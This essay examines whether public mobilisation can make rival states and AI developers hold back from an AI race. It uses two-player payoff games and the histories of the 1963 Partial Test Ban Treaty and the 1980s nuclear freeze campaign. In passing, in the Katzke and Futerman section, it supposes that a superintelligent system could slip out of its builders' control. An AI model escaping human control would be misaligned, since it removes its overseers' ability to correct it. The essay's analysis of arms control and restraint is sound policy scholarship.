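# Coordinating restraint in AI competition: what collective political action can do, and what disarmament movements show

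## Why rivals race and how public pressure could change it

Rivals can keep racing to develop a powerful technology even when they would all prefer the race to slow down, because each expects that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone else. The great powers faced this problem with battleships between the world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union faced it with nuclear weapons. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and their governments face it now. Since the 1950s, people outside government have tried to change the outcome through petitions, marches, strikes, votes, lobbying and refusing work. Such organised action is called mobilisation.

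What a campaign can achieve depends largely on whether it asks for coordinated or unilateral restraint. Restraint is coordinated when two or more rivals each hold back from developing or using something on condition that the others do too, and unilateral when one party holds back regardless of what its rivals do. Arguments about AI often confuse the two. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). A unilateral moratorium might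 do that, but the objection doesn't apply to a prohibition that China also observes. The harder question is whether anyone could bring about such a prohibition.

### Arms control and disarmament

Most of the theory comes from the nuclear age. Disarmament removes weapons, while arms control, a newer idea, limits weapons or their use by agreement between rivals. According to Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, most people concerned with disarmament in the 1950s believed either that the superpowers had to settle their general conflict first or that disarmament would itself improve their relations.

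Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin broke with both views in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that rivals need not become friends first, since even their military relation "involves strong elements of mutual interest". Neither side wants a war that both would regret, both pay for the arms competition, and both would suffer less if a war stayed limited. Michael Krepon reprinted the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) and considered it the most widely used definition of the term.

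Under this definition, an arms control agreement may permit more weapons of some type if the additions make war less likely in a crisis. Many campaigners disliked this consequence, and Larsen and Wirtz report in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (2009) that many supporters of disarmament regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause. Governments also use arms control to seek an advantage over their rivals. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists this motive alongside disarmament and stability, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. So when a movement demands the abolition of a weapon and obtains a limit on its numbers, its government may have wanted that limit for quite different reasons.

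Any such agreement raises the problem of cheating. One party might attempt a breakout, a secret or sudden advance made to gain a lead before the others can respond. Verification is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement, and it does not always require a treaty with inspectors. Larsen and Wirtz count informal and even unilateral steps as arms control, such as the American and Soviet nuclear initiatives of 1991 and 1992.

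### A two-player example

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each choose to restrain or race without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, but only their order matters to the reasoning.

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore A's better choice whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because A would still gain by racing even if it were certain that B would restrain.

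The payoff of 4, though, assumes that a state which races alone enjoys its victory. If racing creates a danger that falls on everyone, including the winner, a lone racer might get only 2. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. Restraint gives A an expected 3*p*, and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint is now a stable outcome, but so is mutual racing, and which one occurs depends on how confident each state is that the other will hold back.

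Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence belongs to the second type. They use an assumption made by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, to argue against racing. That prospect would give a nuclear-armed rival a reason to attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if the state lost control of it. Whoever did control it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. In the paper's example, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, the required *p* falls from one half to one ninth.

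That large fall comes entirely from the value placed on mutual restraint. Even a government that accepts the danger may race if it has little trust in its rival. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States will build its own system if it sees a 10% chance of losing control of it and a 20% chance that China will build one otherwise. Such beliefs can be mistaken. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes the common view that a race is inevitable, arguing that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of one.

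In Roussel and colleagues' more general model, the choice also depends on how far ahead the leader is and how much winning is worth. (The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, so they have a side in the dispute.) As the perceived harm from losing control rises, the two states move from racing whatever the other does, to a game of trust, to restraint whatever the other does. In a lopsided case they call Subversion, the leader is worried enough to pause, but the state behind it takes the opportunity to race. They acknowledge that the model leaves out domestic politics, including the elections that a ruling party has to win.

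Domestic politics can change the first set of payoffs. If a movement penalizes its government for racing, through lost votes or lost cooperation, and the penalty is 1.5, that government gets 2.5 instead of 4 from racing alone, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If both sides race, a government facing the penalty gets −0.5, which is less than the 0 from restraining alone. Any penalty above 1 would make restraint the better choice in both cases. If movements in both countries impose the penalty, both governments choose restraint and each gets 3.

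If only A's movement imposes it, A restrains. B faces no such pressure, so it races, because racing gives it 4 and restraining would give it 3. A's movement has succeeded completely at home, but its country's payoff has fallen from 1 to 0 while the rival's has risen from 1 to 4. This is the central difficulty for any movement that can organise on only one side.

| A's payoff first, then B's | First payoffs | Shared danger | Penalty in both countries | Penalty in A only |
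|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A restrains, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | 0, 2.5 | 0, 4 |
| A races, B restrains | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 2.5, 0 | 2.5, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 1 |
| Stable outcome | Both race | Both restrain, or both race | Both restrain | A restrains, B races |

There are two ways out, both conditional. One depends on how dangerous racing is. If racing alone is worth only 2 to either side, a penalty in A alone is enough. B knows that A will restrain whatever B does, and B prefers the 3 it gets from mutual restraint to the 2 it gets from racing alone. So pressure on A gives B the confidence it lacked. Katzke and Futerman describe the same mechanism as a commitment device, but they doubt that any realistic commitment could be strong enough where a state believes its survival is at stake. The same campaign can therefore help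 or harm its country, depending on how the rival government sees the danger.

The other way out is a conditional commitment, a public promise to stop if named rivals credibly stop too. Suppose voters in A will punish their government for racing if B restrains, but not if B races. Then A does best to copy B: it restrains if B restrains (3 against 2.5) and races if B races (1 against 0). If B knows this, and A can see what B is doing in time to respond, B can't get 4 by racing alone, so it chooses between 3 for restraining and 1 for racing. The promise offers no protection if B can race in secret, because B can then still get 4.

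The rival must also believe the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a related problem, in which a state tries to show beforehand that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. In the model, how much the state gains from exploiting the advantage depends partly on the signal it sent earlier. A domestic movement could make the promise more believable by making it politically damaging to break.

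### Why inspection is hard to agree on

If a conditional promise requires each side to see what the other is doing, inspection is the obvious remedy, but states rarely agree to it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because an inspector who can see enough to confirm compliance will often see other things, such as the state's weak points. They find the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state could always prove its compliance by letting the other side look.

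In their model of this trade-off, the monitoring side needs some minimum chance of detecting a violation, and that minimum rises with the speed of cheating and the gain from it. The inspected side can accept inspection only up to the point where the other side would gain more by using what it learns to attack or arm than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible when the inspection needed to detect violations falls below that upper limit. If inspection revealed only compliance, there would be no upper limit, and a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat, because the monitoring side would notice a violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed.

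Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing Iraq's weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning about his security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to bring down the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to sensitive sites, and American officials took this as evidence of weapons.

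Between the world wars, the same trade-off determined which arms the powers limited. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow their construction and the naval treaties of Washington and London needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces did need inspectors, because civilians could be conscripted and civilian aircraft factories converted to military use quickly. Britain refused inspection because it would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have stopped relying on British help against Germany. During the Cold War, a proposed arms freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which made it possible to count missiles.

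AI looks difficult on this account, since hospitals and armies use the same chips and models. Katzke and Futerman concede that control of AI in general is unlikely to work. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, which for now would need the largest data centres, but they admit that this would be less likely to work if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far less computing power. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, for instance of the neutrons that distinguish one warhead configuration from another, and that no comparable measurement shows what harm an AI system might do. Inspectors might therefore be able to count large data centres but have no accepted way to certify the models trained inside them, so an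 agreement to stop building is in this respect easier to check than one to build safely.

Companies face a version of this problem with more players. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how a developer could verify that its competitors were following best practices. Their proposals included outside audits and precise measurement of computing power.

Earlier scholars had named domestic politics as the chief obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is an obstacle only because the trade-off is usually severe, so each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. If they are right, a public movement is targeting the wrong obstacle, because public pressure cannot produce a safe form of inspection where none exists.

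In their own evidence, the severity of the trade-off was partly a political judgement, which politics could revise. In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States gave up its demand for inspections anywhere at any time and found a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left the factory without revealing the design of the others. Alongside this technical advance, the Soviet leadership changed its mind about inspection after concluding that its generals were protecting their own incompetence more than any military secret. Jane Vaynman's later book goes further. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), it argues that uncertainty from domestic change, including social unrest, can make arms control possible.

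### Five routes from the public to the decision

Making a government lose votes for racing comes closest to the penalty in the example. This works only if the government can lose elections and voters still hold racing against it after news coverage fades. The penalty is the net loss of votes, so if as many voters would punish the government for falling behind China as for racing, the penalty is zero, however large the demonstrations.

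A campaign can also set the agenda, by making a government consider an option it would have ignored or take a danger more seriously. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on how bad they think losing control would be, whether or not they are right. In the example, agenda-setting is what lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. It is especially useful to a movement confined to one country, because evidence of danger can persuade foreign officials whom the movement cannot punish.

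Withholding labour, land or money works without persuading the government. Engineers can refuse to work on a project, a town can refuse to host a site, and a fund can refuse to invest. A refusal hurts the racer more when substitutes are hard to find, so a specialist whom few others could replace has far more leverage than an investor whose money is easy to replace. This route is also the most exposed to the one-sided problem, because stopping work in A does not stop it in B, and some of A's work may move there.

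Stigma is shared disapproval that makes a weapon or practice politically damaging, even for states that have signed no agreement against it. It could in principle put pressure on a rival country that has no movement of its own. But it only works if people know what a government is doing and that government cares whether they disapprove. Training a model in a data centre, unlike using a weapon on civilians, isn't visible to the public, so a secret programme avoids stigma for as long as it stays secret.

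The last route is through experts who talk to their counterparts on the other side. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) credits a community of American specialists with a key role in creating the international idea and practice of nuclear arms control. Because no nuclear war had taken place, leaders had no experience to learn from and depended on the specialists' theories and models. Scientists can raise each side's estimate of *p* and design inspections that expose less, sometimes even where the other government permits no protest. This may not count as public pressure, because officials may listen to experts for reasons unrelated to any movement. But a movement can give officials a reason to ask for the experts' advice.

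### Grading results

Few campaigns succeed or fail completely, so it helps to judge their results in five steps: attention, a domestic decision, talks between the rivals, an agreement, and lasting compliance. Each step needs a separate estimate of the campaign's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the campaign. Separate estimates are necessary because a campaign may cause one step and only coincide with the next.

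Attention is the easiest step to observe, but its cause is easy to misread. A frightening accident can prompt both news coverage and protests, so the protests may not have caused the coverage. The cause of a domestic decision can be misread in a similar way. According to Larsen and Wirtz, the United States gave up chemical and biological weapons because it judged that keeping them would not improve its security even if others kept theirs. A campaign that claimed credit for such a decision would need to show that officials would have judged differently without it. The best evidence is usually what officials said to one another in private, or what a similar government did where no campaign existed.

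Roussel and colleagues observe that expert warnings about AI in the first half of 2023 preceded an American executive order on AI safety, an international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and a set of national safety institutes, and they conclude that perceived danger drives state policy. This order of events fits their conclusion, but it would fit equally well if the new models had alarmed experts and officials separately. None of these measures required anyone to stop developing any AI system.

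Even if a campaign persuades its own government to negotiate, the rival government may refuse. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that enforcement hardly matters until both sides are open, at least in principle, to a deal. If an agreement does follow, factors other than the campaign may explain it. People who marched between 1964 and SALT I could have taken credit for what satellites contributed to that agreement. Jervis attributed the rapid progress under Mikhail Gorbachev less to technology, clever ideas or the balance of power than to change inside the Soviet Union.

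Lasting compliance is the hardest step to achieve and to judge. The naval treaties limited the building of large warships until the mid-1930s, when political change in Germany and Japan ended them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper hostile to much of arms control, contends that the United States tends to observe agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the arms control process. When that happens, an agreement that looks durable to one government is actually the one-sided case, with a payoff of 0. A state can also spend decades keeping a promise not to build something it never planned to build, in which case the campaign that obtained the promise changed very little.

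## The campaign against nuclear tests and the treaty of 1963

On 28 February 1954, by Greenwich time, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb code-named Bravo in the Pacific. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout, the radioactive debris from an explosion, made some 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to one crew member's death. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, describes the worldwide controversy that followed. The campaign that grew out of this controversy wanted an end to all nuclear tests. In 1963 it got the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground.

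### Fallout and the first campaigners

Scientists could already measure fallout from nuclear tests in food, whereas nuclear war was a danger that people had to imagine. Strontium-90, a component of fallout, passes like calcium from cow's milk into children's growing bones and teeth. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised doubts about strontium-90. Scientists outside the Commission had the standing to contradict it. More than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries, including 219 in the Soviet Union, signed a petition against testing organised by the chemist Linus Pauling. American support for a test ban rose from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957.

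Other scientists worked in private. In July 1957, a small group from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Later meetings, known as the Pugwash conferences, let Soviet and Western scientists discuss arms control as private individuals, and many participants also advised their governments.

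The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, began in the same year with a newspaper advertisement. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, wrote it, and 48 prominent Americans signed it. According to Lawrence Wittner's *Looking Back*, the advertisement called for all countries to suspend testing immediately as a first step towards wider arms control. SANE was therefore asking for coordinated restraint from the start. Similar organisations soon appeared in other countries.

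In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested that children's milk teeth would preserve a record of the fallout they had absorbed. That December a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, started the Baby Tooth Survey under the physician Louise Reiss. Volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and each child who sent in a tooth received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The survey collected almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and about 300,000 by 1970. According to Washington University's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*, the committee never took an official position on testing, though many of its members opposed it. The federal Public Health Service paid for the laboratory.

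Accounts of the survey tend to overstate its influence. President Eisenhower announced the suspension of tests in August 1958, four months before the survey began and well before its laboratory opened in 1961, yet the Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably contributed to his decision. The survey could have influenced President Kennedy, because in 1963, before he obtained the treaty, the committee announced that children's uptake of strontium-90 had risen thirty-fold since 1951.

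### A halt without a treaty, 1958–1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests and would not resume them if nobody else tested. This put Eisenhower under pressure, but his officials disagreed about whether anyone could detect a violation. He and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, arranged for Soviet and Western experts to study the question in Geneva that summer. The experts reported that monitoring was largely feasible. The next day, 22 August, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests in September and October, and negotiations on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

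The countries that had stopped testing signed no agreement to do so. Eisenhower's pledge lapsed at the end of 1959, and he declared the United States free to resume, but the halt lasted until September 1961. France, which had made no such pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the other nuclear powers did not resume testing in response.

One reason was that stopping suited both sides. A White House panel chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of 1958, so a halt would preserve that lead. Officials in the State Department thought the Soviet government saw a ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb while giving up little itself. A government that resumed testing in the atmosphere also had little hope of hiding it, and its rival could respond with tests of its own.

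The other reason was blame. In April 1958 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked his advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States", and warned that the country could lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies. The following January John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to propose a ban on atmospheric tests alone. Dulles refused because the Soviets could then break off the talks and leave Washington with all the blame. In terms of the two-player example, racing carried a penalty, mainly for whoever resumed testing first.

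By the summer of 1961 the penalty for breaking the halt was too small to prevent new Soviet tests. The Soviet military was pressing Khrushchev to test, and he was confronting the West over Berlin. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September. At a press conference the following February, Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*, said that the Soviet Union had "secretly prepared" a series of 40 to 50 tests during negotiations. This breakout was possible because the halt covered explosions but not preparations for them, which no outsider was inspecting. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests in April 1962. According to Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962.

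The new tests brought new people into the campaign. Dagmar Wilson, alarmed by the danger and impatient with the cautious men who led SANE, called a meeting at her Washington home in September 1961. Less than six weeks later, on 1 November, women in 60 American cities held a one-day strike for peace. Organisers said 50,000 women took part, but the movement's historian, Amy Swerdlow, could not verify the figure. The network that grew out of the strike picketed, lobbied Congress, urged boycotts of fresh milk and sent 50 women to the disarmament talks in Geneva (Robinson 2021, *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*).

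Women Strike for Peace kept no membership lists, so that anti-communist investigators, who had already damaged SANE, would have nothing to seize. When the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned 14 of the women in December 1962, others came with their children and gave the witnesses roses. The first witness told the congressmen that mothers saw strontium-90 on the breakfast table. The hearing embarrassed the committee and strengthened the movement.

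### Why the full ban failed

A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris, which a foreign government can collect outside the testing country's borders. An underground explosion leaves most of its debris in the rock, so distant instruments have to detect it by its seismic waves, which small earthquakes also produce.

The Geneva experts had proposed a network of about 170 control posts. They estimated that it would detect any test in the air of a kiloton or more, and nine in ten underground tests of at least five kilotons. If the instruments recorded an ambiguous signal, inspectors would have to visit the site. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a visit was necessary, and the negotiators spent the next four years on those questions.

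After a series of American underground tests in late 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, and that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes to check, than the experts had thought. American negotiators presented these findings in Geneva in January 1959. Dulles expected that presenting them would look like a breach of faith, and the Soviets called it a diversion. The Soviets were right to doubt the figures, because the analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes. The work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

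The United States therefore wanted inspections. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a secret paper by the US arms control agency (ACDA), explains that a limited number of inspections each year would deter or detect cheating. The usual American figure in the early 1960s was 20, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified events in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 a year. The Soviet figure was usually three. At first Moscow also wanted a veto over each inspection, and in late 1961 it withdrew its consent to inspections altogether.

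Khrushchev said that inspectors would be spies, and he had reason to worry. Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way of getting "qualified observers" into a closed society, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between checking compliance and exposure.

The two sides came close to a ban twice, first in the spring of 1960, when they agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones and to halt those temporarily. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the halt. They might have done so at a summit meeting, but it failed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

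The second chance came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The month before the crisis, Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash meeting had suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would send out readings without the need for foreign observers. In December Khrushchev offered to accept three of them, along with two or three inspections a year. Washington had been asking for eight to ten inspections, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

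The gap between three inspections and five was small, but each leader had already gone about as far as he could at home. Khrushchev believed the Americans had signalled they would accept two to four, and he had persuaded his colleagues to agree on that basis. He felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Kennedy needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, where conservative Republicans had long insisted on watertight inspection, and his military chiefs wanted to keep testing in any case. The two governments also hadn't agreed on how an inspection would work.

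### The partial treaty

A partial ban, which left out underground tests, did not require inspectors. The United States had proposed one in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected it each time. Khrushchev accepted the idea on 2 July 1963. When the American envoy Averell Harriman arrived in Moscow two weeks later, Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection, and the negotiators turned to the partial ban. They finished the treaty in ten days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. The treaty was close to what McCone had wanted in 1959, when his Commission was trying to protect American testing from a full ban.

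Kennedy then had to get the treaty through the Senate. He won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition would have defeated it, by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, more money for the weapons laboratories and better monitoring of other countries. To build public support, he set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins largely directed. Cousins also appeared on television to debate the physicist Edward Teller, the treaty's best-known scientific opponent. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the required two thirds.

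### How much the campaign caused

Wittner, who has written a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, makes the strongest claims for the campaign, saying in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* that it "produced the treaty". Burr and Montford give it a smaller role. They say that world opinion was one of the pressures on Washington and that years of campaigning helped win public approval for the treaty. But they also say that one of Kennedy's central motives was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. In March 1963 he said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The Soviet government feared a West German bomb, and Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. The missile crisis had also made both leaders more willing to make a deal.

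The evidence for the campaign's influence is strongest for the halt of 1958, because officials said in private that public opinion worried them. Eisenhower told his National Security Council in May 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But this was more than three years before SANE existed, so he was responding to widespread anger at the tests, including among allies, for which no organisation could claim credit. Without that anger, the Soviet announcement of March 1958 would have put far less pressure on Washington. Public opinion probably had a large effect on the halt, though it is hard to say how much of that effect came from organised campaigning.

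Wittner also argues, in History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*, that protest "rattled" Kennedy and made him wait eight months before he resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962. When several thousand women picketed the White House in heavy rain that January, Kennedy watched from a window and said afterwards that he understood why they had come. But in February he was still describing preparations for the tests, so at least part of the delay was practical.

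Cousins's part in the treaty itself is better documented. He carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and in April 1963 he spent six hours persuading an angry Khrushchev that the dispute over the number of inspections was an honest misunderstanding. He then urged Kennedy to make a speech offering a new approach to the Soviet Union, and supplied a draft. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote that the State Department would never have proposed it. Wittner admits that this shows the influence of one exceptionally well-connected man, but thinks that leading a movement gave Cousins more weight. Kennedy and Khrushchev also had other private channels, so they might have reached the same agreement later without him.

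Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later said that Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, rather than the arms controllers inside government, had persuaded the president to support the treaty. Officials seldom credit protesters with changing national security policy, as Meyer observes in *How to Save the World*. But this is one adviser's recollection, and it doesn't explain why Khrushchev agreed.

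The treaty's terms also fit Wittner's view that public alarm mattered. A partial ban was almost ideal for ending fallout but a poor way to stop new nuclear powers, since a country could still develop a bomb through underground tests. Some of Kennedy's own advisers saw this and thought the treaty merely worth a try. But the leaders would have ended up with the same partial ban whatever their motives, because they could not agree on inspections. Most likely, the campaign made an end to atmospheric testing politically valuable, and the missile crisis helped determine when it came. The campaign could not get the full ban it wanted because it could not overcome the dispute over inspections.

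### Testing after the treaty

Between 1951 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 269 tests in the atmosphere and 22 underground. After signing the 1963 treaty they carried out none in the atmosphere and roughly 1,200 underground, the last in 1992. No later year matched the 178 tests of 1962, but the three countries tested more in total after the treaty than before it. China and France never signed, and Burr and Montford count 23 Chinese atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980 and 50 French ones in the South Pacific up to the mid-1970s.

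The treaty worked as a public health measure but did very little to limit the arms race. It ended the largest source of fallout. American government scientists tentatively estimated in 2001 that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Underground tests were more expensive, but both superpowers could afford them and kept developing new warheads.

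Public pressure fell at the same time. Kimball and Boese attribute this partly to the treaty itself, which had removed the most visible and objectionable part of the arms race. According to Meyer, people generally stop protesting when governments appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it. Arms control can therefore reduce opposition to an arms race that is still going on.

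Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* also attributes the movement's decline to exhaustion after a decade of campaigning, better relations between the superpowers, and the Vietnam War, which became the main concern of Women Strike for Peace. The St. Louis committee renamed itself the Committee for Environmental Information and took up other kinds of pollution. But the treaty had made the remaining tests much harder to campaign against. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that some underground explosions still released radioactive gas that crossed borders, and the two superpowers avoided criticizing each other publicly over these possible breaches of the treaty.

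In the United States, protests against nuclear weapons did not reach a comparable size again until the freeze campaign of the 1980s. Governments completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, 33 years after the partial ban. The US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty in 1999, and it has still not entered into force.

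## The nuclear freeze and European missile protests of the 1980s

At the end of the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons between them and planned to build about 20,000 more. Relations were also getting worse. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the US Senate never ratified SALT II, the latest treaty limiting long-range missiles. Two movements grew in response. In the United States, the nuclear freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals. In Western Europe, protesters tried to keep out new American missiles, and many also opposed the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe. Neither movement got what it asked for, but in December 1987 the superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed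 to the treaty.

### Forsberg's proposal

In the late 1960s Randall Forsberg worked as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that talks on a full nuclear test ban had failed over a difference of a few inspections a year, and she wondered why the two sides had not compromised. She went on to study defence policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded a small research institute. In December 1979 she addressed a meeting of peace groups that already wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that she told them the great majority of Americans would agree with them if the groups asked the Soviet Union to stop too.

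Forsberg's four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She had rewritten a demand for unilateral restraint into a proposal for coordinated restraint. She argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so both countries could stop without either falling behind, and that reductions could come later.

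Some specialists wanted a halt soon for a technical reason. Newer missiles were accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. A government that expects to lose its missiles this way may launch them as soon as it receives warning of an attack, and the warning may be false. For this reason, the physicists Feiveson and von Hippel (1983) argued in *The Nuclear Freeze* that countries had to stop deploying such weapons at once.

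Most supporters did not need to follow that argument. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, puts the spread of the idea down partly to its simplicity: anyone could understand a halt, and anyone could hold an opinion on it without mastering the details of missile design. Opponents also found it hard to dismiss a demand on both superpowers as pro-Soviet. (Cortright led SANE, the older anti-nuclear organisation, during these years, so he is describing his own side.)

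The public was also frightened. In a Gallup poll of September 1981, 70% of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility. Ronald Reagan, who had become president that January, told reporters he could imagine the two sides using tactical nuclear weapons in Europe without escalating to all-out war. His administration asked cities to plan for mass evacuation. Meyer adds that movements against nuclear weapons tend to grow when experts and politicians who have lost an argument inside government turn to the public for help. The freeze fits this pattern, since its supporters included the diplomat George Kennan and former CIA director William Colby.

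### From town meetings to Congress

Forsberg planned to win over the peace groups first, then churches, unions and other large organisations, and to enter electoral politics only around 1984. But local campaigners in western Massachusetts put a freeze resolution on the ballot in November 1980, and it passed in 59 of 62 towns. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that these included 30 of the 33 communities that voted for Reagan on the same day. The campaign then turned down offers from East Coast peace groups and set up its headquarters in St. Louis, to show that it belonged to the middle of the country. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze.

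On 12 June 1982 demonstrators filled Central Park in New York for what was then the largest political rally in American history. Wittner and Maar put the crowd at nearly a million, though a photo caption in Cortright's article gives 750,000. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the electorate. It won in every state except Arizona and in all but three of the local votes. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% supported the freeze and 20% opposed it, almost the same as in 1982.

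The pressure on the government was weaker than these numbers suggest. The referendums only advised officials to propose a freeze. A *Newsweek* poll in the spring of 1982 found 60% in favour of a freeze, but 43% had not heard of the campaign. Other polls found that most people did not want a freeze that would lock in a Soviet advantage, and the administration said this one would. Many people who agreed with the freeze when a pollster described it were therefore unlikely to base their vote on it.

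White House staff nonetheless worried about some groups of voters, especially Catholics, who had narrowly preferred Reagan to Jimmy Carter in 1980. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops called for immediate bilateral agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons, in wording taken from the freeze campaign. Maar found an anonymous December 1982 memo that urged the administration to answer the bishops by stressing the president's opposition to abortion. The writer reasoned that Catholics who disliked Reagan's nuclear policy might still vote for him on other grounds. If so, Reagan could lose few votes even if the campaign won the argument about weapons.

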